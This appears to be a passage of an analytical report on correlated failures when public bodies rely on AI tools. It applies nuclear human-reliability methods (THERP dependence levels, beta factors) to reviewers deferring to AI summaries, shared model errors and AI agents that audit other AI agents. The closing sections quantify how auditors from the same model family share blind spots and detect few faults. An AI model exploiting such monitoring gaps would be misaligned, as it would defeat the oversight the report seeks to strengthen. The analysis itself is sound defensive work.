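None of these seven studies measured errors in benefit decisions, court judgments or news investigations. Their models mostly answered short questions with a few permitted answers, whereas a clerk's tool has to select parts of a long file for a digest. If the tool leaves a letter out of the digest, another model may be more or less likely to repeat that omission than to repeat a wrong choice between three labels. Error rates will also differ, which changes the number of joint misses even when ρ is the same.

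The agency and the tribunal could measure ρ by running both tools on the same old files in which someone later found an error. Kohli's estimate stabilized after 200 to 300 items, but the judges in that study were wrong a third of the time. If each tool missed 10% of the errors, 300 files would yield about 30 misses per tool and perhaps a dozen errors that both missed, which is enough to rule out independence but not to estimate ρ precisely. The sample would also exclude errors that nobody ever caught.

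## Human reviewers who see the AI's answer first

In the benefit case, an official and a judge review the AI summaries before the agency and the tribunal make their decisions. If they always noticed what a summary left out, the agency and the tribunal could use the same model without making the same mistakes. The fault tree was based on the assumption that they never notice, but they probably sometimes do. Nuclear engineers face the same question when one operator checks another's work. They have a standard method for estimating how likely the checker is to miss a mistake, but little evidence supports the estimates.

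### Five levels of dependence

Swain and Guttmann's 1983 *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, from Sandia National Labs, sets out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Let k be the probability that a second person fails when the first person's work has no influence. If the first person has failed, the second person's probability of failure varies with the level of dependence between them. The last column applies the formulas to a reviewer who would miss 5% of errors when working alone.

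| Level | Formula | Chance of a miss after the first error |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 5% |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 9.8% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 18.6% |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 52.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, write all five as one formula,

a + (1 − a)k

where a, the degree of dependence, is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. It is as if the second person repeated the first error with probability a and otherwise worked independently. When both people have the same error rate, a equals ρ, the correlation between their errors. Two AI models from different families, with the ρ of 0.34 measured on product descriptions, would fall between moderate and high.

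When a reviewer reads an AI summary, the AI takes the place of the first person. The illustrative fault tree gave the official and the tribunal separate miss rates of 8% each. With high dependence, each would miss 54% of the errors hidden by the model's omission, and both would miss 29%. The probability of the cut set M, O, N would then fall from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 34,000. With moderate dependence it would be about 1 in 220,000, so the estimate depends heavily on the level chosen.

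Swain and Guttmann chose the values by judgment. In the NRC's 1980 draft of the handbook, they made "no apology" for this and hoped others would verify their speculations. According to Yang and Park, analysts have instead used the equations unchanged for more than four decades. Herberger and Boring criticise the levels for not spanning the range of dependence consistently. The widest gap is between 1/2 and 1. The draft left it empty because values there would change the joint probability only by a factor of two at most.

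Yang and Park have begun to estimate *a* from experiments. They used records of students starting up a simulated reactor, because professional operators rarely made mistakes on such a simple simulator. For eight pairs of actions, *a* ranged from 20% to 100%, so even the lowest value was above the moderate level. These estimates are probably too high. Each is based on 12 to 16 trials, and all eight pairs had at least one joint failure. Yang and Park also assumed a *k* of 0.1%, although the students failed the first action of a pair in 6% to 33% of trials.

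### How analysts choose a level

The 1980 draft has guidelines for choosing a level of dependence but no fixed rules. Dependence increases when two tasks are close in time or space, when they serve the same function, and when the people doing them have similar training, status and responsibilities. An analyst who is unsure between two levels should choose the higher one. When one person checks another, Swain and Guttmann considered zero dependence "most unusual" and complete dependence unlikely.

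A later method, SPAR-H, uses the same five levels and bases the rating on whether the two actions involve the same crew, the same location, little time between them and no new cues. Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, trace dependence between larger actions to mindset. People who misunderstand a situation keep making mistakes until new information changes their minds. A different crew or a long delay may not help, because an organisation's beliefs can persist despite both.

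Whaley and Kelly give the example of an incident at a reactor that was shut down for maintenance. A relief valve stuck open and drained about 2,000 gallons of coolant in the 17 minutes before the operators closed off the leak. The NRC's analysts had to consider what would have happened if the operators had not noticed. Whaley and Kelly assigned zero dependence between failing to notice the leak and later failing to add water, because the pumps would have started to malfunction and set off alarms.

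Swain and Guttmann's 1980 draft describes a technician who sets up his test equipment wrongly and then finds that one instrument after another seems to need adjusting. They judged that the second adjustment would make him suspicious nine times out of ten. An official who reads one summary of one claim gets no similar repeated sign that something is wrong, such as a doctor's letter missing from the summary.

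The NRC has since developed a model of how a first failure changes the context of later actions. An omission in an AI summary changes that context because it changes what the reviewer reads. By any of these guidelines, an official who decides from the summary alone would have high or complete dependence on it. An official who also reads the file might have less, depending on how carefully people read a file when they think they already know what is in it.

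### Doctors who received wrong advice

Researchers have tested this kind of reliance most directly in medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an experiment, run between June and August 2025, in which 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the doctors received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

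The doctors given error-free advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, and those given flawed advice did so in 76.1%. The second figure averages cases with wrong advice and three cases with sound advice. If this group did as well as the other on the sound cases, they were right in only about 62% of the cases with wrong advice. That would be an error rate of 38%, four times the other group's.

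The trial had no group without AI, so placing this result on the THERP scale requires an assumption about k. The table is an illustrative reading of the result and was not part of the trial.

| Assumption | k | Errors after wrong advice | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors without AI err as often as those with sound advice | 9.5% | 38% | 0.32 |
| Doctors without AI err in 25% of cases | 25% | 38% | 0.18 |
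| As in the first row, but only the 70% who consulted the AI could be misled | 9.5% | 51% | 0.45 |

All three values lie between moderate (0.14) and high (0.50). The course evidently did not fully protect the doctors from the effect, and the trial did not compare ways of reducing it. The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so it matters little here that ChatGPT-4o is an old model. Newer models may give wrong advice less often, which could make doctors less likely to question their advice.

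### Law students who reviewed debt cases

The best evidence that AI assistance helps reviewers comes from the Superior Court of Los Angeles. When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment, and staff attorneys check whether the papers meet the legal requirements. They have about four minutes for each debt-collection case. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built a tool that checks seven requirements, recommends an answer on each, and links each answer to highlighted passages in the file (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026).

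In one experiment, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training and were randomly assigned to work with or without an AI tool. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. The tool raised average accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time per requirement by about a quarter. By a calculation from the published tables, the students without AI missed 22 of 89 defects and those with AI missed 14.

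The benefit varied by type of defect. Students with AI missed 7 of the 19 defects in debtors' addresses, while students without it missed 6, and both groups missed 3 of the 6 defects in the chain of ownership. Worledge and colleagues warn that there were too few defects to draw firm conclusions. The time limit may also have favoured the tool, because the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied.

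Still, the tool looks better when compared with the actual court. In a random sample of 92 requests, Worledge and colleagues found six with defects that should have prevented a judgment, and the court had granted all six.

The students deferred to some wrong recommendations on points that students without AI judged correctly, but they caught most of the tool's mistakes. That puts them below high dependence on the THERP scale, whatever their unaided error rate, because a reviewer at the high level repeats more than half of the earlier errors. This interpretation is again not the researchers' own, and it covers both wrong objections to sound cases and missed problems.

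The links to the file may explain why the students seem to have deferred less than the doctors, since checking a quoted date takes seconds and checking a diagnosis means reasoning through the case again. However, Worledge and colleagues did not test the tool without links, so they cannot tell how much the links helped. The links also show only what the AI found, and for each step it retrieved four or ten pages from files that averaged about 55 pages. If it missed a page that contradicted its answer, the highlighted quotation would still be accurate, and the reviewer would have to look elsewhere in the file to find the contradiction.

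Evidence from working officials is more limited. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, reports that judges followed one risk-assessment tool's recommendations 70% of the time, though they would have made many of the same decisions without it. The review also describes frequent overrides and a study of 62 judges in which some did better than the algorithm, perhaps because they made better use of information it lacked. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which a chatbot helped benefits caseworkers answer factual questions when its own answers were accurate.

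### How reviewers can improve and still miss more together

The Los Angeles study measured reviewers one at a time, so it could not show whether two assisted reviewers would miss the same defects. Suppose, for illustration, that the official and the judge each miss 15% of errors when they work alone, independently of each other. Both then start to use the same AI tool, which overlooks 10% of errors. When the tool points out an error, each of them misses it only 2% of the time. When the tool overlooks it, dependence is high and each misses it 57.5% of the time. Each of them now misses

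0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.575 = 0.0755

or 7.6% of errors, about half as many as before. But both miss

0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.575² = 0.0334

or 3.3%, up from 2.3%. In terms of the difficulty function, the tool has made most cases very easy and a tenth of them hard for everyone who uses it.

This calculation assumes that the errors the AI overlooks are no harder for people to catch than other errors. The last column of the table shows the result if unaided reviewers instead miss half of the errors the AI overlooks, but still miss 15% of all errors.

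| Who sees the AI's answer | Both miss, if the AI's errors are no harder for people | Both miss, if they are harder |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| Both | 3.3% | 5.7% |
| Only the official | 1.1% | 4.0% |

A pair of reviewers does worst in both columns when both see the same AI answer. Whether it is better to show the answer to one reviewer or to neither depends on how much the cases that are hard for people overlap with those that are hard for the AI.

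The comparison also depends on how good the reviewers are without help. If each missed 40% of errors for lack of time, 16% of errors would get past both. The same tool, again with high dependence and with its errors no harder for people, would reduce that to 4.9%. Giving all reviewers the same tool could therefore help an overworked court, even though the reviewers' remaining misses would be more correlated, but it could make a careful court worse.

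### Four ways to arrange the work

In their draft, Swain and Guttmann use a tax return to show how working arrangements affect dependence. If someone adds up the figures and immediately adds them again in the same order, dependence between the two attempts is high. Adding them from bottom to top the second time lowers it, but a badly written 3 can still look like an 8 both times. If the person repeats the work a day later without looking at the first attempt, dependence is essentially zero for the arithmetic. But if an instruction on the form is ambiguous, the same person will probably misread it the same way again, so dependence is high or complete.

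The levels below apply this reasoning to AI-assisted review. They are illustrative judgments, not measurements.

| Arrangement | Level | What can still cause a shared miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer sees the AI's answer first | High | The AI's answer, the file, an ambiguous rule |
| Reviewer records a decision, then sees the AI's answer | Low | The file, an ambiguous rule, less careful reading by someone who expects the AI to catch errors |
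| Second reviewer sees neither the AI's answer nor the first decision | Zero or low | The file, an ambiguous rule |
| A colleague redoes a sample of cases without AI | Zero or low in the sample, unchanged elsewhere | The file, an ambiguous rule |

None of the trials above compared a reviewer who sees the AI's answer first with one who decides first. *Man and machine* describes a 2019 experiment in which people who received algorithmic advice changed their predictions in only 7% of cases. If people hold on to a judgment they have already made, deciding first would protect them from wrong advice but also make them ignore some good advice. It would also take more time. The students in Los Angeles saved the most time on requirements that otherwise meant searching through many pages, and a reviewer who decides first still has to do that search.

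Hospitals have long used second reviewers, and two nurses often check the same medication. Human Reliability (2024), a consultancy, distinguishes independent double checks from "primed" ones, in which the second person already has information from the first. A reviewer who reads the AI's answer before the file is doing a primed check. But the consultancy also cites a 2020 review that found insufficient evidence that double checking leads to fewer medication errors than single checking, so a blind second review may achieve less than its THERP level suggests. A blind reviewer also can't catch the AI's omissions if given the AI's summary instead of the original file.

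Redoing a sample catches errors only in the cases someone happens to draw, but it lets an office measure dependence instead of guessing. Yang and Park's formula is

a = (m − wk) / (w(1 − k))

Here w is the number of errors the AI missed, m is how many of those the assisted reviewers also missed, and k is how many of them unaided colleagues missed. If the AI missed 40 errors, and the assisted reviewers missed 22 of those while their unaided colleagues missed 6, then a = (m − k)/(w − k) = (22 − 6)/(40 − 6), or about 0.47, just below the high level.

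The office can calculate the 0.47 without knowing about errors that both groups missed. If both groups had missed four of the 40 errors, the office would count only 36, with 18 missed by assisted reviewers and 2 by their unaided colleagues, and (18 − 2)/(36 − 2) is still 0.47. But it would underestimate the unaided miss rate as 2 in 36, when the true rate was 6 in 40.

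## Which shared failures can be counted

An office that redoes some of its cases without AI can estimate how strongly its own reviewers depend on a tool. To tell other offices what to expect, it would need a failure rate, which is a number of failures divided by a number of chances to fail. Such a rate is meaningful only under four conditions:

1. The people who keep the records agree on what a failure is.
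2. They know how many demands there were, including those on which nothing went wrong.
3. They know which components the shared cause could have reached.
4. Conditions have stayed stable enough for the past to be a guide to the future.

Suppose a newspaper finds 30 people who lost a benefit because an AI summary left out a document. That is alarming if the agency used the tool on 1,000 claims, but much less so if the agency used it on a million. The newspaper also does not know how many other offices used the same model, or whether the developer has since replaced it.

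### How nuclear plants count shared failures

US law requires reactor operators to report some shared failures. The rule, published in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), covers any event in which one cause disables two independent trains of a safety system, or at least one train in each of several systems. *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (Federal Register, 2000) explains a related criterion, which covers single causes that could have stopped trains in different systems from working. This criterion can apply to a design mistake that someone finds before anything breaks. In 2022, the Surry plant in Virginia reported that both cooling units for a room of emergency electrical equipment had received the wrong type of fan belt.

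*CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) describes how analysts at Idaho National Laboratory combine these reports with the nuclear industry's own database of component failures, which also supplies the records of ordinary single failures needed for comparison. The analysts classify each common-cause event by its cause and coupling factor and assign it an *impact vector*, a list of the probabilities that the event amounted to one failure, two failures and so on.

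If a shared cause stops all three pumps in a group, the vector is [0, 0, 1]. If it stops two, the vector is [0, 1, 0]. If the pumps only deteriorated, or the analyst doubts that the failures had the same cause, the vector might be [0.81, 0.18, 0.01]. These are the probabilities of one, two and three failures if one pump had certainly failed and each of the others had a 10% chance of failing. Analysts add up the vectors, so an ambiguous event counts as a fraction of a double or triple failure, and they don't have to choose between including it in full and discarding it.

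The industry has had trouble with the third condition too. The first version of the 2020 estimates included plants with only one turbine-driven pump in their auxiliary feedwater system, where two could never fail together. The correction left only the five plants with more than one, whose 15 years of records for these pumps contained no common-cause events and at most one independent failure.

Analysts have repeatedly dropped old data to keep conditions comparable. The 2003 update left out events from before 1985 because failures had become much rarer since then. Later updates moved the starting date to 1991, 1997 and then 2006, each time making the record more relevant but shorter.

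Analysts supplement sparse data with a prior, as in the earlier diesel generator example. For motor-driven pumps that failed to start between 2006 and 2020, the record has about 340 independent failures and four common-cause events. Weighted and scaled to groups of two, the four events count as 1.35 double failures. The prior adds 0.47, giving an α₂ of 0.0108, with a 90% interval from 0.0017 to 0.026.

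Pumps that started and then stopped within an hour had no common-cause events. The estimate is still 0.0085 because the prior contributes half of a double failure. But the interval runs from 0.00002 to 0.033, and the upper end is about 1,400 times the lower one.

### A field that is running out of failures

Cases like the second one are becoming more common because American reactors have fewer and fewer shared failures. In the counts below, a failure is "complete" if every component in the group failed outright, close together in time and from a clearly shared cause.

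| Period | Common-cause events | Per year | Complete failures of a group | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | 164 | 32.8 | 25 | 5.0 |
| 2002–2006 | 106 | 21.2 | 23 | 4.6 |
| 2007–2011 | 78 | 15.6 | 14 | 2.8 |
| 2012–2016 | 44 | 8.8 | 5 | 1.0 |
| 2017–2020 (four years) | 13 | 3.3 | 2 | 0.5 |

Fewer failures are presumably good for safety, but they make the failure rate harder to estimate. By a standard calculation, two complete failures in four years are compatible with a true rate between about 0.06 and 1.8 a year. Ma and colleagues call the shortage of events one of the biggest problems for future estimates and think analysts may need a new method. The next update will use data from 2011 to 2025, so it will exclude several of the years with more events.

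Institutions that use AI would start from a worse position because they have no equivalent of the 164 earlier events from which to build a prior, and they cannot wait 15 years for data on one model when developers replace models within months. The ways AI can cause a shared failure meet the four conditions to different degrees, and the discussion below starts with the easiest to count.

### Outages of shared services

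A login service either works or it doesn't. Its operator can log every minute of downtime, and users notice at once. Because the service runs continuously, its failure rate is measured per hour rather than per demand. Suppose two offices each rely on a cloud host that is down 0.1% of the time, or nearly nine hours a year. If they use separate hosts that fail independently, both offices will be down at the same time for about 32 seconds a year. If they share a host, both will be down at the same time for nearly nine hours a year.

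Information about the third condition is usually missing, because nobody has a list of all the offices that depend on a particular host. An inventory like the one for the benefit case would provide that list.

Grouping outages by cause can be harder than counting them, as a series of failures in November 2026 showed. *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages at banks* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes three within five days. Microsoft's email and messaging services failed on a Thursday, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the country the next day, and JPMorgan Chase lost online banking and payments the following Monday.

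Each organisation gave a different explanation. Microsoft blamed a software bug from July, heavy traffic and reduced server capacity. The FAA said a flood of data had destabilised old air traffic equipment, and Chase blamed a bug in its own systems. None of them blamed AI or reported a cyberattack. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin repeated an unnamed contact's theory that AI was responsible, but in the same interview called the incidents "all individually unrelated". The AI critic Gary Marcus doubted that the companies had been fully candid.

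Going by the published explanations, these failures do not count as a common-cause failure, because the 1998 criteria require a single shared cause. But they may have been linked indirectly. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) cites a news report in which experts attributed most of the failures to attempts to fix vulnerabilities that AI had found. If they are right, the rush to install patches was a coupling factor, even though each patch failed in its own way.

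An analyst could record this doubt in an impact vector. If two of the services belonged to one common-cause group, and the analyst saw a 20% chance that patching had caused both outages, the vector would contain 0.2 double failures and 1.6 single failures. Customers of Bank of America, Wells Fargo and US Bank also reported delays that Monday, but on transactions involving Chase. Counting complaints by bank would have given four failures, although there was one failure, at Chase, and three functional dependencies on it.

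### Faulty updates

The CrowdStrike failure of 2024 had an undisputed shared cause. On 19 July, the security company sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers, and Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million of them crashed. The number of crashes is known fairly well, but it is unclear how many computers could have crashed, because CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes and computers that were switched off during that time escaped. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of similar updates that CrowdStrike and its competitors had sent without trouble, and the rate would still rest on a single event of this size.

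The crash was obvious, and a tribunal whose computers had stopped would have postponed its hearings. But if a faulty update to an AI model made the summarising tool skip handwritten letters, the tribunal would still decide its cases on time and get some of them wrong. Even Microsoft's bug, which eventually stopped the service, went undetected from July to November. A bug that only changes what people read could go undetected for much longer.

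Vendors' notices and press reports cover crashes much better than silent faults. To measure silent faults, an office could keep a fixed set of old files with known contents and have the tool summarize them before and after each update. The failure rate would be the share of tested updates that made the summaries worse. This method works only if the vendor announces its updates, and three of the four bodies in the inventory receive them automatically.

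### Errors in shared case data

If a scanner drops a page, the paper original shows what the file should have contained, so there is little room to argue about what counts as a failure. Existing records of these failures are still poor. An agency can count complaints about missing documents, but claimants complain only if they see the file and notice that a page is missing.

The best substitute is to compare a random sample of files with the originals, but the sample has to be large. If staff check *n* files and find no faults, they can be 95% confident only that the true fault rate is below about 3/*n*, or 1% for 300 files. In the earlier illustration, the scanner lost a decisive page in one claim in 1,000, so a sample of 300 claims would contain no such case about three times in four.

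Sampling only refusals helps, because the harm is in claims that were wrongly refused. If the agency refuses a quarter of all claims, and the lost page always leads to a refusal, the fault affects one refusal in 250, and the chance that a sample of 300 misses it falls to about 30%. Checking every file automatically would be better still, for example by comparing the number of pages scanned with the number in the file. An automatic count would not detect a page that is present but illegible, so some manual checks would still be necessary.

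### Shared model errors and planted test cases

The studies of shared model errors base their rates on a known number of questions that every model answered, and most records have no such total. But these rates may not apply to benefit files, and nobody knows how many real files contain an error that a model could miss.

Planted test cases can bring the method closer to the agency's actual work. An auditor could take genuine claims that the agency rightly granted, change the names, and attach to each a refusal that ignores the decisive document. The auditor then gives every check the same cases and records which checks catch each faulty refusal. The set also needs some correct refusals, because otherwise a tool that objects to everything would get a perfect score.

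Suppose the auditor plants 200 errors and two tools each miss 10% of them. If their misses have the 0.34 correlation that Amazon's researchers found between model families, about eight errors would get past both tools, compared with two if the misses were independent. Eight is enough to reject independence, but the 95% interval for the true share of errors that both tools miss runs from 1.7% to 7.7%. Two hundred errors are far too few to measure how often all four bodies miss the same one. If one error in 500 gets past all four, 200 planted errors will probably include none of that kind, and finding ten would take about 5,000.

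Staff at nuclear plants do something similar when they start a standby pump now and then to find out whether it works. Such tests can miss faults, as routine tests did with the undersized valve motors. An auditor who plants only missing letters learns nothing about how the checks handle an ambiguous rule. People may also behave differently if they recognise a test. Running the cases through the AI tools alone saves the tribunal's time, but it leaves out the judge who might have caught the error.

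Re-deciding a random sample of real cases can reveal mistakes that nobody thought to plant, but it takes far more work than planting errors. If the agency wrongly refuses 50 of every 1,000 claims, reviewers would have to redo 4,000 to find 200 errors, even if they caught every one. They would miss some, including those where the decisive fact was never in the file. An office could reasonably use a small random sample to learn what kinds of error occur and then plant those kinds in larger numbers.

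### Deference by reviewers

Software can easily log how often officials accept an AI tool's answers, but a high acceptance rate alone doesn't show that they defer to the tool. A rate of 97% could come from officials who correct every mistake made by a tool that is right 97% of the time, or from officials who let through 70% of the mistakes made by a tool that is right 90% of the time.

The missing denominator is the number of times the tool was wrong. An office can estimate it by having colleagues decide a sample of cases again without seeing the AI's answer, or it can plant a known number of wrong answers, as in the trial with doctors in Pakistan. In live work, someone would have to stop each planted answer before it affected a real claimant.

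Either method gives a number for one office, one tool and one way of working. The number could change quickly, because officials may check the tool more carefully for a while after seeing it make an embarrassing mistake, and less carefully after a long run without mistakes.

### Shared instructions and defaults

In the inventory, the tribunal and the ombudsman each use a vendor's template. Suppose both vendors copied theirs from the same source, which limits every digest to two pages. In 10,000 cases, that limit might cause an important letter to be left out 300 times. The resulting 3% rate can't be used to estimate how often vendors write bad templates, because all 300 omissions result from one decision about one template, just as the 8.5 million computer crashes resulted from one faulty update.

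Whether the limit is a failure is also debatable, because judges may catch more errors by reading two pages than by skimming ten. An office can run the same sample of files with and without the limit and count how many decisions change, but this measures only the effect of that one instruction. Pressure to clear a backlog might lead every office to choose short digests, and auditors would find that pressure even harder to count.

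### What incident records add

Public databases already record AI failures, and the one most relevant to institutions lists court decisions about invented material. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on content invented by AI, and a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The list had 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 by 10 October 2026.

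The total tripled in under ten months, but more people may have used AI tools, or judges may have become more suspicious, so the increase does not show that the tools became three times as unreliable. Vaquill AI, a legal data company that analysed the list, notes that nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged. It counted 587 American entries involving lawyers, and 466 of them recorded the AI tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified". For most of these cases, an analyst cannot tell whether two lawyers' fabrications came from the same model.

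Some legal research tools do have a rate with a denominator. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. The fourth condition is the problem, because the companies have presumably changed their tools since the tests.

The list also depends on courts noticing the errors. In *Mata v. Avianca*, one of its best-known cases, two American lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court questioned them, they submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge was not relying on ChatGPT, so the fake copies did not hide the fake citations. But judges' own work can contain such errors. In October 2026, an appeals court vacated a Mississippi judge's injunction and reassigned the case. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*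 (Robinson, 2026) reports that the judge's orders had cited invented parties and quotations and a case that does not exist. If courts relied more on AI and looked up fewer citations themselves, the list could get shorter even as the number of errors grew.

An invented citation is also about the easiest AI error to prove, since anyone can check whether the case exists. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a range with invented citations at one end and arguments that subtly hurt the client at the other. Such arguments seldom lead to a court decision about AI, so few of them appear on the list.

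General collections have looser definitions. The AI Incident Database groups reports of the same event into one entry, which prevents double counting, but it words some entries as allegations. Newsroom America reported on another tracker that listed a court case as an AI failure, although the lawyer denied using AI for the passage and the court did not establish that AI was responsible. These collections are useful for identifying what can go wrong, but not for estimating how often it does.

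Mandatory reporting could improve the count of failures. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes this reporting as an early warning system that should help authorities identify harmful patterns.

The Commission expected the duty to report incidents under Article 73 to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment from July 2026, has delayed the rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those that affect access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Incident reporting can hardly begin in earnest before these dates, because the provisions that define a high-risk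 system are also postponed. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The American reactor rule would still be the better template for finding shared failures. It requires operators to report when one cause disables two trains, even if nobody was hurt, whereas the European duty applies only after a serious incident. If an AI model leaves the same letter out of two summaries and both bodies uphold the refusal, the provider will probably never hear of it.

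The reports may also go to different places. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Office will supervise systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and will receive some of the incident reports. In the benefit case, two vendors resell a model that another company developed, so their reports would presumably go to national authorities, and someone would have to compare them to notice the common model. The authorities will not be able to calculate failure rates unless they also collect the number of cases each system handles.

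| Channel, from most to least countable | Existing record | What is missing | Best substitute | Defensible number? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outages of shared services | Operators' logs | Which offices depend on the service | Logged hours plus an inventory | Yes |
| Faulty updates | Vendors' notices, reports of crashes | Number of updates, silent faults | Fixed set of old files, run before and after each update | Yes for small faults that tests reveal, not for rare disasters |
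| Errors in shared case data | Complaints and corrections | Faulty files that nobody noticed | Random refusals compared with the originals | Yes, for one agency |
| Shared model errors | Benchmarks, lists of invented citations | Number of real cases with an error to catch | Planted test cases, re-decided random sample | For pairs of tools and the kinds of error tested |
| Deference by reviewers | Logs of accepted answers | Number of wrong answers among them | Planted wrong answers, blind re-decision | For one office and tool, for a limited time |
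| Shared instructions and defaults | Templates and manuals | Comparable instructions, an agreed definition of failure | Same files under different instructions | No, only the effect of one instruction |

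## The beta factor applied to AI auditors and to a benefit decision

Two hundred planted errors are enough to estimate roughly how often two tools miss the same error, but not how often four checks all miss one. An analyst needs a model to get the second figure from the first. Ghanem and Al-Bander's scheme for grading AI audits, published in September 2026, includes such a model. It treats an AI system and the AI agent that audits it as redundant components, and applies Karl Fleming's beta factor to the faults that both miss.

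### The auditor as a redundant component

The model begins with what the auditor and the audited system have in common, such as a model family or a connector to the same data. Suppose the shared model family makes both of them miss a share c₁ of faults, the shared connector makes both miss a share c₂, and these two causes are independent of each other. The probability that at least one of them defeats both systems is then

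c = 1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)

Each further shared component adds another bracket. When no shared component interferes, each system still misses the fault with probability q, independently of the other. The audited system had its own chance to notice the fault, so the model counts it as a reviewer too. One reviewer misses a fault with probability

p = c + (1 − c)q

and k reviewers with the same shared components all miss it with probability

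c + (1 − c)qᵏ

The beta factor is c/p, the share of one reviewer's misses that come from a shared component.

Suppose a shared model family defeats every reviewer on 4% of faults and a shared connector on 1%, and that each reviewer independently misses 5% of the remaining faults (q). Then c, the share of faults that every reviewer misses through a shared cause, is 4.96%. One reviewer misses 9.7% of faults, two both miss 5.2%, and three all miss 5.0%. A hundred reviewers would still all miss 5.0%. Adding reviewers with the same model and connector can't bring the rate below c, because it shrinks only qᵏ.

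An auditor that shares nothing with the audited system avoids the floor. If the two systems each miss 10% of faults independently, 1% of faults get past both. One unrelated auditor therefore catches more faults than any number of same-model auditors whenever c is above 1%. Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that this auditor is an ideal that nobody can buy. Under their assumptions, 4.9% of faults get past both systems if the auditor uses a different vendor's model, and 1.4% if it combines several vendors' models with a rule-based program. Both figures are still below the 9% floor they assume for auditors from the same model family.

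They also acknowledge that nobody can yet estimate c₁ or c₂. Treating c₁ and c₂ as independent overstates c when the two components fail through the same mechanism. For example, a connector that blurs handwriting and a model that reads handwriting badly would often cause errors in the same letters.

### From two effective votes to a beta factor of 0.46

For want of data on audits, Ghanem and Al-Bander took a value of β from Kohli's panel of nine AI judges, which carried about as much information as two independent votes. The calculation has four steps:

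1. Nine judges are worth two votes if the average correlation between their errors is 0.4375, since 9/(1 + 8 × 0.4375) = 2.
2. If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their misses have that correlation, both miss 0.01 + 0.4375 × 0.09, or 4.94%.
3. The model gives 10% for one reviewer and 4.94% for two only if c is 0.046 and q is 0.056.
4. β is therefore 0.046/0.10, or 0.46.

Ghanem and Al-Bander compare this with the range of 0.005 to 0.05 that IEC 61508 gives for diverse programmable electronics, and call the difference an order of magnitude. The lower range comes from the IEC's hardware checklist, not from measurements.

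The value also depends on the panel. Kohli's judges had a measured correlation of 0.39, which gives a β of 0.42 if 2.18 votes is not rounded down to two. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges were worth 3.51 votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.21. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) is closer to auditing, because its six AI systems looked for errors that researchers had planted in astrophysics papers. The correlation between two systems' detections ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. The table, which does not come from the papers, applies the same conversion to each panel.

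| Panel | Correlation of errors | Implied β at a 10% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nine judges, rounded to two votes | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Nine judges, as Kohli measured them | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 0.21 (0.13–0.28 in smaller panels) | 0.22 (0.14–0.30) |
| Pairs in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* | 0.20–0.54 | 0.22–0.57 |

The 10% miss rate is also an assumption. Kohli's judges were wrong about a third of the time, and nobody knows whether the errors of more accurate judges would be equally correlated.

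### An audit that detects 5.9% of faults

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the model to an imaginary company where an AI agent matches invoices to orders and flags anything suspicious. The company's internal audit team runs a second agent from the same model family, which repeats the matching from the provider's logs. The calculation covers only faults that the first agent missed, such as a duplicate invoice with altered payment details.

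The paper assumes a β of 0.90 for two agents from the same family. With a miss rate of 10%, both agents miss 9.01% of all faults, so the second agent catches only 9.9% of the faults that got past the first. The paper also assumes that the internal team reports 60% of what its agent finds. The audit therefore detects and reports 5.9% (0.099 × 0.6) of the faults it could in principle see, which is the paper's headline figure. If an operator hides a fault by rewriting the log, the model gives a detection rate of zero whatever the value of β, because the auditor has nothing to find.

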